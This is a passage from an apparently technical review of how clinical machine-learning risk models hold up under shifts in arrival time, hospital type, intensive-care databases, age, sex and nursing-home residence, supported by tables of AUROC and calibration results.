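None of the differences is significant. Eke Kurt and colleagues planned only the comparison in the bottom row in advance. It puts nights and weekends in one group, but in the other two comparisons the score did slightly better at night and slightly worse at weekends. If those differences are real, they could cancel out in the combined group. When the researchers divided the week into five periods, AUROC ranged from 0.799 on weekend days to 0.855 in the evenings, but chance could easily explain the spread (p = 0.56).

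The data do not rule out a meaningful drop at weekends. Before the analysis, the team decided to count results as clinically similar if they differed by less than 0.08. That margin is generous, larger than the winter drop of 0.06 at the invented hospital, but the weekend interval still extends slightly past it.

Calibration was about equally poor during and outside working hours. The researchers took their expected risks from an earlier Dutch study, which gave 1.7% for a low score, 12.0% for a medium one and 65.2% for a high one. Outside working hours, 305 events occurred and 376 were expected, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.81. The paper reports a ratio of 0.79 for working hours, although its own patient counts give 0.82. The calibration intercept was −0.352 outside working hours and −0.351 during them. The score overestimated risk because the Istanbul patients differed from the Dutch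 ones, so correcting it for the hour of arrival would not help. The paper does not give calibration for weekends or nights separately.

Care did differ outside working hours. Diagnosis took a median of 168 minutes instead of 146, and 79% of patients had the full series of troponin tests, compared with 91% during working hours. With fewer repeat tests, doctors may have missed some heart attacks, and the study would then have counted those patients as having stayed well. Among patients outside working hours who had the full series, the AUROC was 0.841, close to the 0.830 for the whole group, so any missed heart attacks probably made little difference to the AUROC.

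This study reported subgroup results for a fixed score, without retraining, so it cannot show whether a model trained on daytime patients would work at night. The HEART score is also unusually robust to changes in routine, because it always uses the same five items and awards no points for the hour of a blood test or the number of tests, which many machine learning models do use. Eke Kurt and colleagues searched the literature up to the end of 2024 and found no earlier study that had reported this widely used score's results by time of arrival.

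### What the timing of a test reveals

In the Boston records that Agniel and colleagues studied, the hour of a white blood cell test could matter more than its result for predicting three-year survival. The table gives the share of patients alive after three years.

| When staff ordered the test | Low result | Normal result | High result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 am | – | 85.4% | – |
| 4 pm | 93.0% | – | 91.4% |
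| Sunday | – | 87.8% | – |
| Wednesday | 87.4% | – | 88.8% |

Patients with a normal result at 4 am did worse than patients with an abnormal one at 4 pm. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. The time since the previous test also helped predict survival. Of patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, 78.9% survived, compared with 97.4% of those with an abnormally low count after at least a year without a test.

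The link between the hour of a blood test and survival arises partly because most people who have blood taken at 4 am are inpatients rather than outpatients. Clinical setting explained some of the link, but not all of it. The hour would therefore be less useful in a model for inpatients than these figures suggest.

The amount of data in a record is also a clue to how ill the patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) grouped 10,000 surgical and other anaesthesia patients by how ill they were. Patients in the fourth severity class had laboratory results on five times as many days as those in the first.

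These clues may appear nowhere else in the record, but Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on them might work only at the hospitals where it was developed and would need updating as routines change.

### What happens when ordering habits change

Suppose doctors order a lactate test, which helps detect severe sepsis, only when a patient worries them. They test 200 of 1,000 patients. Of those 200, 40 die, as do 16 of the other 800. A simple model uses only whether a patient had the test, and predicts a 20% risk of death if so and 2% if not. The hospital then starts testing everyone who arrives, while the patients and their care stay the same.

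| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 200 | 1,000 |
| Deaths predicted | 56 | 200 |
| Deaths observed | 56 | 56 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The model now predicts a 20% risk for everyone and ranks patients no better than chance. A real model has other inputs, so its performance would drop less, but it would make the same kind of error. A change from day to night can also cause this error, as with the 2 am blood sample.

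In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (October 2026) measured how much intensive-care models gain from trends and measurement timing, and how well that gain holds at other hospitals. The models were trained on 7,762 Boston patients from MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. One version used mainly the latest measurements, a second added trends and variability, and a third also added when and how often staff took each measurement. Pike tested all three on later patients at the same hospital and on patients at 204 other hospitals in eICU.

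| Inputs | AUROC, same hospital | AUROC, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus trends | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus timing and frequency | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends helped in both places. Timing and frequency helped only in Boston, and even there the gain was small.

When Pike trained models on eICU patients, adding timing improved predictions both at eICU hospitals kept out of training and in Boston. The improvement remained after Pike cut the eICU training set to 7,762 patients, so the number of patients does not explain it. A model trained on many hospitals may learn which habits they all share, but the two databases differ in other ways that could also explain the result.

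Pike then deleted measurements to imitate less frequent monitoring and scored the eICU-trained models by log loss. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, averaged over patients, so lower is better. If a patient dies, a predicted risk of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a predicted risk of 10% gives a loss of 2.30. The table shows how adding timing and frequency changed the log loss.

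| Measurements available | Change from adding timing and frequency |
|---|---|
| All | −0.004 |
| A random half | −0.001 |
| A random quarter | +0.005 |
| All except the last 12 hours | +0.018 |

The extra inputs helped a little on complete records. With the last 12 hours deleted, they hurt performance by more than four times as much as they had helped. The model had probably learned to treat sparse monitoring as a sign of a stable patient, so that the deletions made sick patients look stable.

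Retraining the model on records that kept a random quarter of the measurements restored the benefit but raised its log loss on complete records by 0.018. A hospital whose monitoring varies between day and night could not fix the problem just by training for whichever period has fewer measurements.

These deletions are cruder than the gaps in real hospital data. Short-staffed nurses still check the patients who worry them most, so real gaps would fall mainly on stable patients and would probably harm predictions less. They could also harm predictions in a different way, for example if staff measured only the sickest patients and the model had no recent data on anyone else.

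Sepsis models seem to have the same weakness. Pike cites *Observation-process features are associated with larger domain shift in sepsis mortality prediction* (2026), by Yamamoto, Tohyama and colleagues, which found that models predicting sepsis deaths transferred less well between MIMIC-IV and eICU when their inputs described observation patterns. Both studies tested models across databases, so neither measured how performance changes between day and night within one hospital.

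### Finding the cause with a split

Of these studies, only the Toronto preprint trained models on one season or part of the day and tested them on another. Its design could not show whether ordering habits affected the results. An evaluator with a hospital's own records could find out by running a weekday-to-weekend split twice, once with inputs that describe the timing and frequency of tests and once without.

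If the model with timing inputs scores 0.03 below its weekend-trained reference, while the model without them matches its own reference, the timing inputs are the likely problem. The developer can drop them or train on weekend patients too. If both models match their references but score lower than they did on weekdays, weekend patients are harder to predict.

A third possibility is that both models rank weekend patients well, but more of these patients die than predicted. Late treatment or unrecorded illness, such as frailty, could cause this. The evaluator cannot distinguish these causes from the split alone and would need staffing levels, treatment times or better measures of severity, which Walker and colleagues also lacked.

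## Do models carry over between academic and community hospitals?

In the Toronto study, models trained in academic hospitals worked well in community hospitals, but models trained in community hospitals did worse in academic ones. Research elsewhere suggests that hospital type is a poor guide to whether a model will transfer. Models that predict death tend to lose a few hundredths of AUROC at a new hospital, whatever its type. Models that predict staff decisions, such as moving a patient to intensive care, can fail even when transferred between two academic hospitals. Patients at academic hospitals also seem harder to predict, which could make a loss that occurs in both directions appear in only one.

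### What the label stands for

An academic hospital trains doctors and usually takes complicated cases that smaller hospitals refer to it. A split by hospital type changes many things at once:

| What differs | How it can affect a model |
|---|---|
| Referrals and severity | Academic hospitals see more patients with cancer or transplants, for whom abnormal results may be routine |
| Specialist services | A community hospital may transfer its sickest patients, who then leave its records alive |
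| Staffing | Where more doctors are on duty, patients may have tests sooner |
| Test availability | A missing result can mean that nobody thought the test necessary, or that the hospital doesn't offer it |
| Coding | Thorough coding makes the same patients look sicker |
| Record system | Two hospitals may store one measurement under different names or units |
| Location | Neighbourhoods differ in age, income and illness |

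Differences in record systems can stop a transfer before anyone tests the model. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* describes an attempt to move a septic shock score to another intensive care unit, where researchers could readily match only 38 of its 54 inputs to the local records. Shock also developed sooner in the original Boston data, where half of the patients who went into shock did so within 20 hours, compared with 44 hours at the new unit.

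If a model scores 0.03 lower in community hospitals, any of the differences in the table could be the reason. Evaluators can rule out size and region by matching large academic hospitals with large community hospitals in the same region. Matching on specialist services is harder, because there may be few community hospitals that offer the same ones.

Researchers can also measure how well models transfer between hospitals of the same type. If performance drops by the same 0.03 when a model moves from one academic hospital to another, the drop in community hospitals is only weak evidence that hospital type matters.

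In a leave-one-hospital-out test, the evaluator trains a model on every hospital except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each hospital. From the separate scores, the evaluator can see whether the model does worse at community hospitals in general or only at one unusual site. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* used this design with 1,782 patients. The AUROC was 0.769 when the model was tested on its own training patients and 0.753 on patients from the left-out hospitals. Some of that small drop is ordinary overfitting, so the change of hospital probably lowered the AUROC by even less.

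### Predicting death in American intensive care units

*Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018) found that standard models for predicting death in hospital performed worse at outside hospitals, by varying amounts, even when researchers scaled the data separately for each hospital. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) measured the loss more systematically in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*. They took the ten eICU hospitals with the most stays, trained a logistic regression on 14 inputs at each, and tested it at the other nine. They drew the same number of stays from every hospital and repeated the process 100 times. They also grouped hospitals into four regions and tested models trained in one region on the others.

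| | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| Stays drawn from each | 1,631 | 5,000 |
| Median AUROC after the move | 0.801 | 0.804 |
| Median change in AUROC | −0.018 | −0.001 |
| Middle half of the changes | −0.065 to +0.032 | −0.017 to +0.016 |
| Median calibration slope | 0.853 | 0.968 |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so the model overestimates risk for high-risk patients and underestimates it for low-risk patients.

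Each hospital is the source as often as it is the target, so differences in how hard each hospital's patients are to predict cancel out in the average over all pairs. They cancel only roughly in the median, but −0.018 is still a reasonable estimate of the change in performance when a model moves from one of these hospitals to another.

The wide spread of changes is less informative, because chance alone could produce it. The in-distribution test used a tenth of each hospital's sample, or about 163 stays, of which perhaps ten ended in death. With so few deaths, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.08. Singh and colleagues calculated the spread over individual draws as well as hospital pairs, so it includes this sampling error.

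The hospital with the most stays stands out more clearly. Models trained there lost a median of 0.087 when tested at other hospitals. Its death rate was much lower than elsewhere, and its own patients' outcomes may simply have been easy to predict.

Singh and colleagues attribute the better results between regions to pooling hospitals, but the regional samples were also three times as large, so the study cannot separate the benefit of more hospitals from that of more patients. They also examined hospital type as a cause of differences in the data, and found that region, number of beds and teaching status explained some, but not all, of the variation in patients' characteristics between hospitals. Every pair of hospitals differed significantly by maximum mean discrepancy, but the size of the difference was only weakly correlated with the drop in performance.

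### Training on several intensive-care databases

In the 2023 preprint *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues trained neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis using four databases: MIMIC-IV, eICU, HiRID and the Dutch AUMCdb. They trained on one database at a time, and also on three together while leaving out the fourth. The preprint preceded the 2024 journal article *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning*.

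The table compares models trained on three databases with reference models trained on the target database. It covers only the outcomes and databases for which the preprint's main text reports reference scores. For some of these reference models, the ranges in the abstract differ from those scores by up to 0.02.

| Outcome | Target database | Target-trained reference | Trained on the other three | Difference |
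|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | HiRID | 0.842 | 0.791 | −0.051 |
| Death | MIMIC-IV | 0.861 | 0.833 | −0.028 |
| Kidney injury | HiRID | 0.826 | 0.683 | −0.143 |
| Kidney injury | AUMCdb | 0.885 | 0.856 | −0.029 |
| Sepsis | eICU | 0.741 | 0.711 | −0.030 |
| Sepsis | MIMIC-IV | 0.816 | 0.787 | −0.029 |

Four of the six losses are about 0.03. The two larger ones are both in HiRID, at 0.051 for death and 0.143 for kidney injury. Among models trained on a single database, the largest loss was also for kidney injury, at 0.21 when a model trained on AUMCdb was tested in eICU. The recorded frequency of kidney injury ranged from 19% in AUMCdb to 42% in MIMIC-IV. Rockenschaub and colleagues note that such differences may reflect the patients, the quality of the records or both. If hospitals measure kidney function differently, the model has to predict a somewhat different outcome at each one.

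A sepsis model that moved from eICU to MIMIC-IV shows why the target-trained reference matters. Its AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.769, which looks like perfect transfer. A model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.824 there. In the identity from earlier:

(0.769 − 0.749) = (0.824 − 0.749) + (0.769 − 0.824)

+0.020 = +0.075 − 0.055

Sepsis was much easier to predict in MIMIC-IV, and this hid a transfer loss of 0.055.

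Models trained on several databases did about as well on a new one as the best model trained on a single database. This is useful because a developer usually cannot know in advance which single database will suit a new hospital. However, the models trained on several databases had worse calibration and often overestimated risk.

Rockenschaub and colleagues also tried five training methods designed to favour patterns that hold across hospitals. None consistently beat ordinary training. One method raised the kidney-injury score in HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it in each of the other three databases.

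Simpler models may carry over better between hospitals. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared models on data from a European university hospital and MIMIC-IV, and found that logistic regression and similar methods transferred more reliably than complex ones, which often overfitted to local patterns.

### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, sells a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals have used. Because the model is fixed, researchers can compare its performance across hospitals without training anything. Lyons and colleagues tested the first version in nine hospitals of one network in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (2023). The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several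 illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases.

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the figures for each hospital.

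| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |

The correlation between sepsis frequency and AUROC in this table is −0.80, but only −0.21 without hospitals A and B. The pattern therefore depends mainly on these two hospitals, which may differ from the others in many ways. The table also does not show which hospitals are academic.

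Epic has since released a second version, which hospitals can adapt to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Michigan and Oregon each contributed one academic centre for complex cases, Emory contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth contributed a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance.

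| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Median length of encounter, days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUROC, one result per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, every score during the stay | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

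All four systems had fine-tuned the model on their own records, so the differences mostly reflect how hard sepsis is to predict in each system's patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to spot when patients arrive with it than when it develops during a complicated stay.

The share of short visits probably affects the AUROC too. In an invented example, a model ranks sepsis patients above patients without sepsis in 97% of pairs when the patient without sepsis is on a short visit, and in 80% when the visit is longer. If 80% of patients without sepsis are on short visits, the AUROC is 0.94. If 30% are, it is 0.85, even though the model ranks each kind of pair as well as before. In the table's fifth row, patients with long stays count more because the model scores them more often. Emory falls behind Oregon in that row, so the apparent advantage of the systems with community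 or safety-net hospitals depends partly on how the evaluator counts patients.

A hospital that copies another's alert threshold could miss many more cases than it expects. A score threshold of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan has to lower it to 14 to catch the same share.

*Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) tested a sepsis model developed at Duke University's academic health system in four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system. AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. This fits the Toronto finding that transfer from academic to community hospitals was good, but emergency departments also see many patients whom a model can easily rule out, which can raise AUROC. Comparing the Duke model with one trained at Summa would show how much performance was lost in the transfer.

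### Foundation models: from Boston to Chicago

Developers first train a record-based foundation model on many patients' records, typically to predict the next entry, and then adapt it to predict particular outcomes. Such a model might transfer better between hospitals than one trained for a single task, because it has learned general medical patterns.

Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for electronic health records*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on MIMIC-IV, a set of records from a Boston hospital, and tested it at the University of Chicago's hospital. The model has the architecture of a language model, but its input is coded record entries instead of text. The researchers fine-tuned it on Boston patients to predict each of four outcomes from the first 24 hours of a stay, then fine-tuned it further on a small group of Chicago patients.

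| Outcome | Boston | Chicago, no local training | Chicago, after local training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.910 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.789 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Later move to intensive care | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Later mechanical ventilation | 0.867 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

Predictions of death worked just as well in the other type of hospital, but predictions of moves to intensive care became nearly useless. Burkhart and colleagues point out that death is a distinct and well-documented event, whereas moves to intensive care depend on hospital policies and free beds.

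The locally trained model can serve as a rough reference for how well a model performs when trained on target data. For intensive care, the total drop was 0.180, of which 0.029 reflects harder prediction in Chicago and 0.151 reflects poor transfer. Local training also improved predictions of ventilation but worsened predictions of death and long stays. The local training set had 6,997 stays, only about 150 of which ended in death, and it came from patients first admitted during the first five weeks of the pandemic.

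Both hospitals are academic, so a split by type would have put them in the same group. The Boston records end in 2019 and the Chicago records run from March 2020 to March 2022, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the hospital from that of COVID-19.

Boston test patients had an average of 97 entries in their first 24 hours, compared with 405 for Chicago test patients. In Boston, records that long mostly belonged to patients already in intensive care. A model that had learned to associate long records with intensive care would therefore misjudge ordinary ward patients in Chicago. This is an inference from the averages, but a developer could test it by removing entries from the Chicago records.

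*External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* found a similar problem with an earlier type of model. Models trained on data from many hospitals to predict which children would need intensive care performed much worse at one hospital. New models built there with the same method and inputs performed very well. The researchers also attributed the worse performance to the outcome being predicted, which depends on beds, staffing and local protocols.

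Zheng (2026) writes in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* that the behaviour of newer foundation models on new groups of patients is poorly understood.

### Is transfer really one-way?

Toronto's one-way result could arise even if the transfer loss were the same in both directions. The AUROC changes reported earlier would then mean a loss of 2.55 points each way, with academic patients 1.45 points harder to predict:

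Community to academic: −1.45 − 2.55 = −4.0

Academic to community: +1.45 − 2.55 = −1.1

The sepsis results make this plausible, because the second Epic model also scored lower at academic centres after local fine-tuning. But sepsis is a different outcome, and the Toronto changes alone aren't enough to tell whether the loss was equal. To find out, the evaluator would need to compare each transferred model with its reference model trained on the target data.

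If models trained at academic hospitals do transfer better, this could be because they learn from more patients, more hospitals or a broader range of illnesses. The four-database study provides some evidence that the number of patients matters. Models trained on MIMIC-IV and eICU transferred best, and these databases had 52,045 and 113,382 stays for predicting death, while the European databases had fewer than 13,000 each. MIMIC-IV comes from a single hospital, so a model does not need data from many hospitals to transfer well. But both large databases are American, and models transferred especially well between those two.

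Other results suggest that the number of training hospitals matters. In Pike's study, a model trained on many hospitals made better use of test timing at other hospitals than a single-hospital model did, even when it was trained on no more patients. However, the children's intensive-care model shows that training on many hospitals is not always enough for a model to carry over.

eICU could support an experiment to separate these explanations, since researchers can group its hospitals by teaching status, size and region. The evaluator would train one model on teaching hospitals and another on non-teaching ones, matched by region and number of beds, and test both at new hospitals of each type. If the teaching-hospital model transferred better, the evaluator would then change its training data in one respect at a time.

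| Change to the teaching-hospital data | Likely reason if the advantage disappears |
|---|---|
| Same number of stays and deaths as the other set, from all the original hospitals | More patients |
| Same number of stays, from fewer hospitals | More hospitals |
| Same number of stays, with ages, diagnoses and severity matched to the other set | Broader range of patients |

The sample would be adequate but not large. After exclusions, Singh and colleagues had 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals, or about 390 each. Twenty hospitals of that size would supply about 7,800 stays and, at a 6% death rate, about 470 deaths. The evaluator would need to repeat the experiment with different hospitals, because one unusual site could still influence the result.

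### When adding hospitals makes predictions worse

More data reduces random error, but data from a different kind of hospital can introduce systematic error. Suppose a community hospital has data on 200 past patients of a certain kind, whose true risk of death is 10%, and can add data on 1,800 similar-looking patients from another hospital.

| Risk at the added hospital | Expected estimate | Typical error, percentage points |
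|---|---|---|
| No hospital added | 10.0% | 2.1 |
| 11% | 10.9% | 1.1 |
| 16% | 15.4% | 5.5 |

The typical error combines random variation with the difference between the expected estimate and the true 10%. Adding a similar hospital halves this error, and adding a very different one more than doubles it. The palliative patients at Toronto's Hospitals 2 and 3 are an extreme case. Their death rates were 27% and 86%, and the combined rate was 65%, which is far too high for Hospital 2 and far too low for Hospital 3.

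The developer can give the model the hospital's identity as an input, but this does not help at a hospital missing from the training data. Training a separate model for each hospital avoids the problem if there are enough records. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), several of whom work for the health software company Dedalus, trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at a German community hospital and a specialised heart and diabetes centre. They then tested each model on later years at the same hospital. AUROC stayed stable, though calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis. They did not test any model at the other hospital, so the study does not show whether the models would carry over.

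Small hospitals may not have enough data to build their own models. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes three Dutch hospitals that each use a readmission model built on their own data, which takes time and money and is difficult for hospitals with few patients. In the comparison of the European university hospital with MIMIC-IV, outside data helped only when local data were scarce or unavailable. Small community hospitals are therefore the most likely to benefit from other hospitals' records, but they also have the fewest patients for checking whether those records fit their own patients.

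## What do splits by age, sex, ethnicity and nursing-home origin test?

A split by hospital type changes the patients, the staff and the record system together. A split by age, sex, ethnicity or place of residence can stay within one hospital, so it comes closer to testing a change in the patients alone. In the published results, training on one sex and testing on the other barely reduces performance. Models trained on younger adults do much worse on the oldest patients, but outcomes for those patients also seem harder for any model to predict. For nursing-home residents, recorded survival can mean something different, because some patients return to the home to die and the hospital's records count them as survivors. Ethnicity data are often too sparse or unreliable to support a split.

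### Age and sex in intensive care

Avati and colleagues divided their patients in three ways: into Boston adults, Boston newborns and Chinese children; into men and women; and into five age bands of adults. They tested how well seven algorithms, from logistic regression to neural networks, predicted death in hospital, a stay of at least three more days, and a stay of at least seven more days.

Training a model on the opposite sex made little difference to how well it predicted death. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted women's deaths with an AUROC of 0.816 when trained on women and 0.823 when trained on men. For men's deaths, the AUROC was 0.814 when trained on men and 0.804 when trained on women. Across all seven algorithms, training on the opposite sex changed the AUROC for death by at most 0.019, and sometimes improved it. This is mildly reassuring for hospitals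 where the share of women is rising, such as veterans' centres.

Age mattered much more. The table shows results for random forests trained on patients aged 15 to 50.

| Tested on ages | Death rate | AUROC, death | Calibration error, death | AUROC, three more days | AUROC, seven more days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–50 | 7.2% | 0.784 | 0.119 | 0.757 | 0.753 |
| 50–60 | 9.7% | 0.790 | 0.185 | 0.772 | 0.712 |
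| 60–70 | 11.9% | 0.712 | 0.201 | 0.752 | 0.743 |
| 70–80 | 14.6% | 0.706 | 0.220 | 0.716 | 0.694 |
| Over 80 | 19.9% | 0.623 | 0.264 | 0.713 | 0.688 |

The test group of patients over 80 includes about 300 deaths, so chance cannot explain a drop of 0.16. The other six algorithms also did much worse at predicting death in this group.

The calibration results are harder to interpret. To calculate the error, the researchers sorted patients into bins by predicted risk and averaged the gaps between predicted and observed deaths, giving larger bins more weight. By this measure, a model that predicted zero risk for everyone would have an error equal to the death rate, which was 0.072 for the youngest band and 0.199 for the oldest. The random forest did worse than that in both bands, so its calibration was already poor before the shift. Its error also rose by about as much as the death rate did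 (0.145 against 0.127), so part of the increase may reflect the higher death rate among older patients.

### Are the oldest patients simply harder to predict?

For the age split, the target-trained reference would be a model trained on patients over 80. Avati and colleagues describe training on each group in turn, but all their published age results, including those in the appendix, come from models trained on ages 15 to 50. Their code is public, so a researcher with access to the data could produce the missing results.

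The predictions of longer stays offer a partial substitute. For stays of at least three more days, logistic regression fell from 0.722 in the youngest band to 0.558 in the over-80s, while the random forest, trained on the same patients, fell only from 0.757 to 0.713. Since the random forest still predicted this well for the over-80s, most of the drop in logistic regression must come from poor transfer. One possible cause is MIMIC-III's false age of 300 for patients over 89. If the researchers left it in, a linear model would give these patients extreme scores, whereas a random forest trained on under-50s would treat them like anyone else over 50.

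For death, no algorithm scored above 0.667 on the over-80s, so this comparison doesn't help. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*. They used the records of 212,140 Stanford inpatients to predict at admission whether they would die in hospital. Their model, trained on all ages, had an AUROC of 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 45 but 0.73 for those aged 75 to 90. Separate models for each age group generally did no better. Death was therefore harder to predict in older patients, even when the training data included many of them.

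The gap between the youngest and oldest bands in Boston was also about 0.16, but the cause may be different. The Stanford model predicted death from past records, before any results from the current stay were available. Its younger patients probably also included many women admitted to give birth, who are easy to rank as low-risk.

### Training on adults and testing on newborns

Avati and colleagues included splits that nobody would use in practice, such as training on adults and testing on newborns, to test minimum safety. In their view, a model should still rank such patients no worse than chance, and its confidence should fall when its predictions get worse.

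Many of the models failed this test. A neural network trained on newborns had an AUROC of 0.440 for adult deaths, worse than guessing, yet it was more confident about practically every adult than about any newborn. Confidence here meant how far the predicted risk was from 50%. The researchers point out that this measure is questionable when deaths are rare, because a predicted risk of 40% counts as less confident than one of 1%, even if good evidence supports the higher figure.

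A hospital can prevent this failure without a robust model by blocking predictions for patients outside the age range in the training data. An extreme split is more useful for checking whether a model gives any warning about unfamiliar patients, including those no simple rule would catch.

The test set contained only about eight newborns who died, so an AUROC of around 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.1. Models trained on adults scored from 0.122 to 0.946 on newborns, depending on the algorithm. Another weakness of the tests on children is that the country, hospital and coding system change along with age, since the children were treated in China and the adults in Boston.

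### Why nursing-home residents may differ from their records

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients who live at home and then uses it for nursing-home residents. Residents are older on average, which is covariate shift. A resident might also have a different risk from another patient with the same record, which would be concept shift.

Two 85-year-olds with identical blood pressure and laboratory results can have very different chances of recovering if one is frail, and many hospital records contain no measure of frailty. *Impact of frailty on the performance of the National Early Warning Score* tested this vital-signs score in COVID-19 inpatients. Its AUROC for death in hospital was 0.73 for patients without frailty and 0.61 for frail patients, although the confidence intervals overlapped. *One Score Fits All?*, a 2026 review, cites a Danish study in which an earlier version of the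 score underestimated the risk of death in patients over 80.

A nursing-home resident may have chosen not to have resuscitation or intensive care. A model might then wrongly treat the absence of intensive care as a sign that the patient is stable. Palliative care can cause a similar error, because staff may stop routine blood tests for a dying patient.

Sepsis is harder to diagnose in elderly patients because their symptoms are often vague, according to *Predictors of Mortality in Elderly and Very Elderly Emergency Patients with Sepsis*. *Application of the Sepsis-3 Consensus Criteria in a Geriatric Acute Care Unit* followed 272 patients with suspected sepsis and found that two standard scores predicted death in hospital with AUROCs of only 0.676 and 0.626.

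Hospitals may lack a nursing-home resident's medical history, because many residents have dementia and cannot describe their symptoms, and the home may keep its notes in a separate system. Even a full list of illnesses may not help much. *Charlson comorbidity index has no incremental value for mortality risk prediction* reports that in 4,318 Dutch residents with COVID-19, a standard index of other illnesses added nothing to age and sex in predicting death.

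### How well do scores work for residents?

Direct comparisons are rare. *Predictors of Mortality for Nursing Home-Acquired Pneumonia*, a systematic review, found that the use of standard pneumonia scores in nursing-home residents was not clearly established. *Protein C activity as a potential prognostic factor for nursing home-acquired pneumonia* (Oi, Ito and colleagues, 2022) tested two such scores at a Japanese hospital. The Pneumonia Severity Index had an AUROC of 0.818 for patients living in the community and 0.712 for residents. The AUROCs for CURB-65, a simpler score, were 0.790 and 0.657 respectively.

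This looks like poor transfer, but the death rates in each severity class suggest otherwise.

| Severity class | Community patients | Died | Residents | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 167 | 0.6% | 2 | 0% |
| 4 | 111 | 10.8% | 43 | 7.0% |
| 5 | 37 | 27.0% | 30 | 30.0% |

If residents had died at the same rate as community patients in the same class, about 12.8 of them would have died, and 12 did. A given class carried about the same risk in both groups, with no sign of concept shift. AUROC fell because nearly all the residents were in the top two classes, which left few low-risk patients for the score to rank correctly. CURB-65 has a similar problem because it gives a point for being over 65, and 74 of the 75 residents received that point.

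Twelve deaths are too few to rule out a substantial difference in risk. The study also excluded patients with a terminal illness, for whom treatment limits and palliative care would matter most.

Living in a nursing home may also be a proxy for needing a lot of care. In *Does Source of Admission Matter?*, Plotnikov, Babaganov and colleagues (2026) compared 167 residents with 334 patients who lived at home but were also classed as dependent on nursing care. Of the residents, 18.6% died in hospital, compared with 23.7% of those from home. The difference was not significant, and the study could reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more. Still, if a model performs worse on residents, the evaluator should repeat the test on dependent patients who live at home. If it performs worse on them too, the developer should add a measure of dependence to the inputs.

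### When "died in hospital" changes its meaning

Most of the models described so far predict death in hospital, which depends partly on where patients spend their last days. Leaving aside the few who die after more than 30 days in hospital:

P(dies in hospital | X) = P(dies within 30 days | X) × P(dies before discharge | dies within 30 days, X)

The first factor on the right describes the patient's illness. The second also depends on whether someone outside the hospital can care for a dying patient. If a nursing home can, the hospital may discharge the patient there. The second factor then falls, and the patient enters the data as a survivor. This is concept shift even if the illness and treatment stay the same.

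In *Acute hospital admissions among nursing home residents*, 16% of residents died in hospital, but 29% had died by 30 days after discharge, so nearly half of these deaths would count as survivals in a model of in-hospital death. For residents admitted with tumours, the figures were 23% and 49%. Practice also varies widely between places. *Hospitalization and Death Acceptance* cites a systematic review in which the share of residents who died in hospital ranged from 6% to 77% across studies.

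The patients studied by Plotnikov and colleagues show how the choice of outcome can affect a comparison.

| | From nursing homes | From home |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| Survivors who died within 90 days of discharge | 28.7% | 24.3% |
| All who died by then | 41.9% | 42.2% |

The bottom row combines the two counts. Fewer residents died in hospital and more died soon after leaving, but the totals were almost identical. Neither difference was significant, so this may be chance, but the same pattern would appear if hospitals were discharging residents to die elsewhere.

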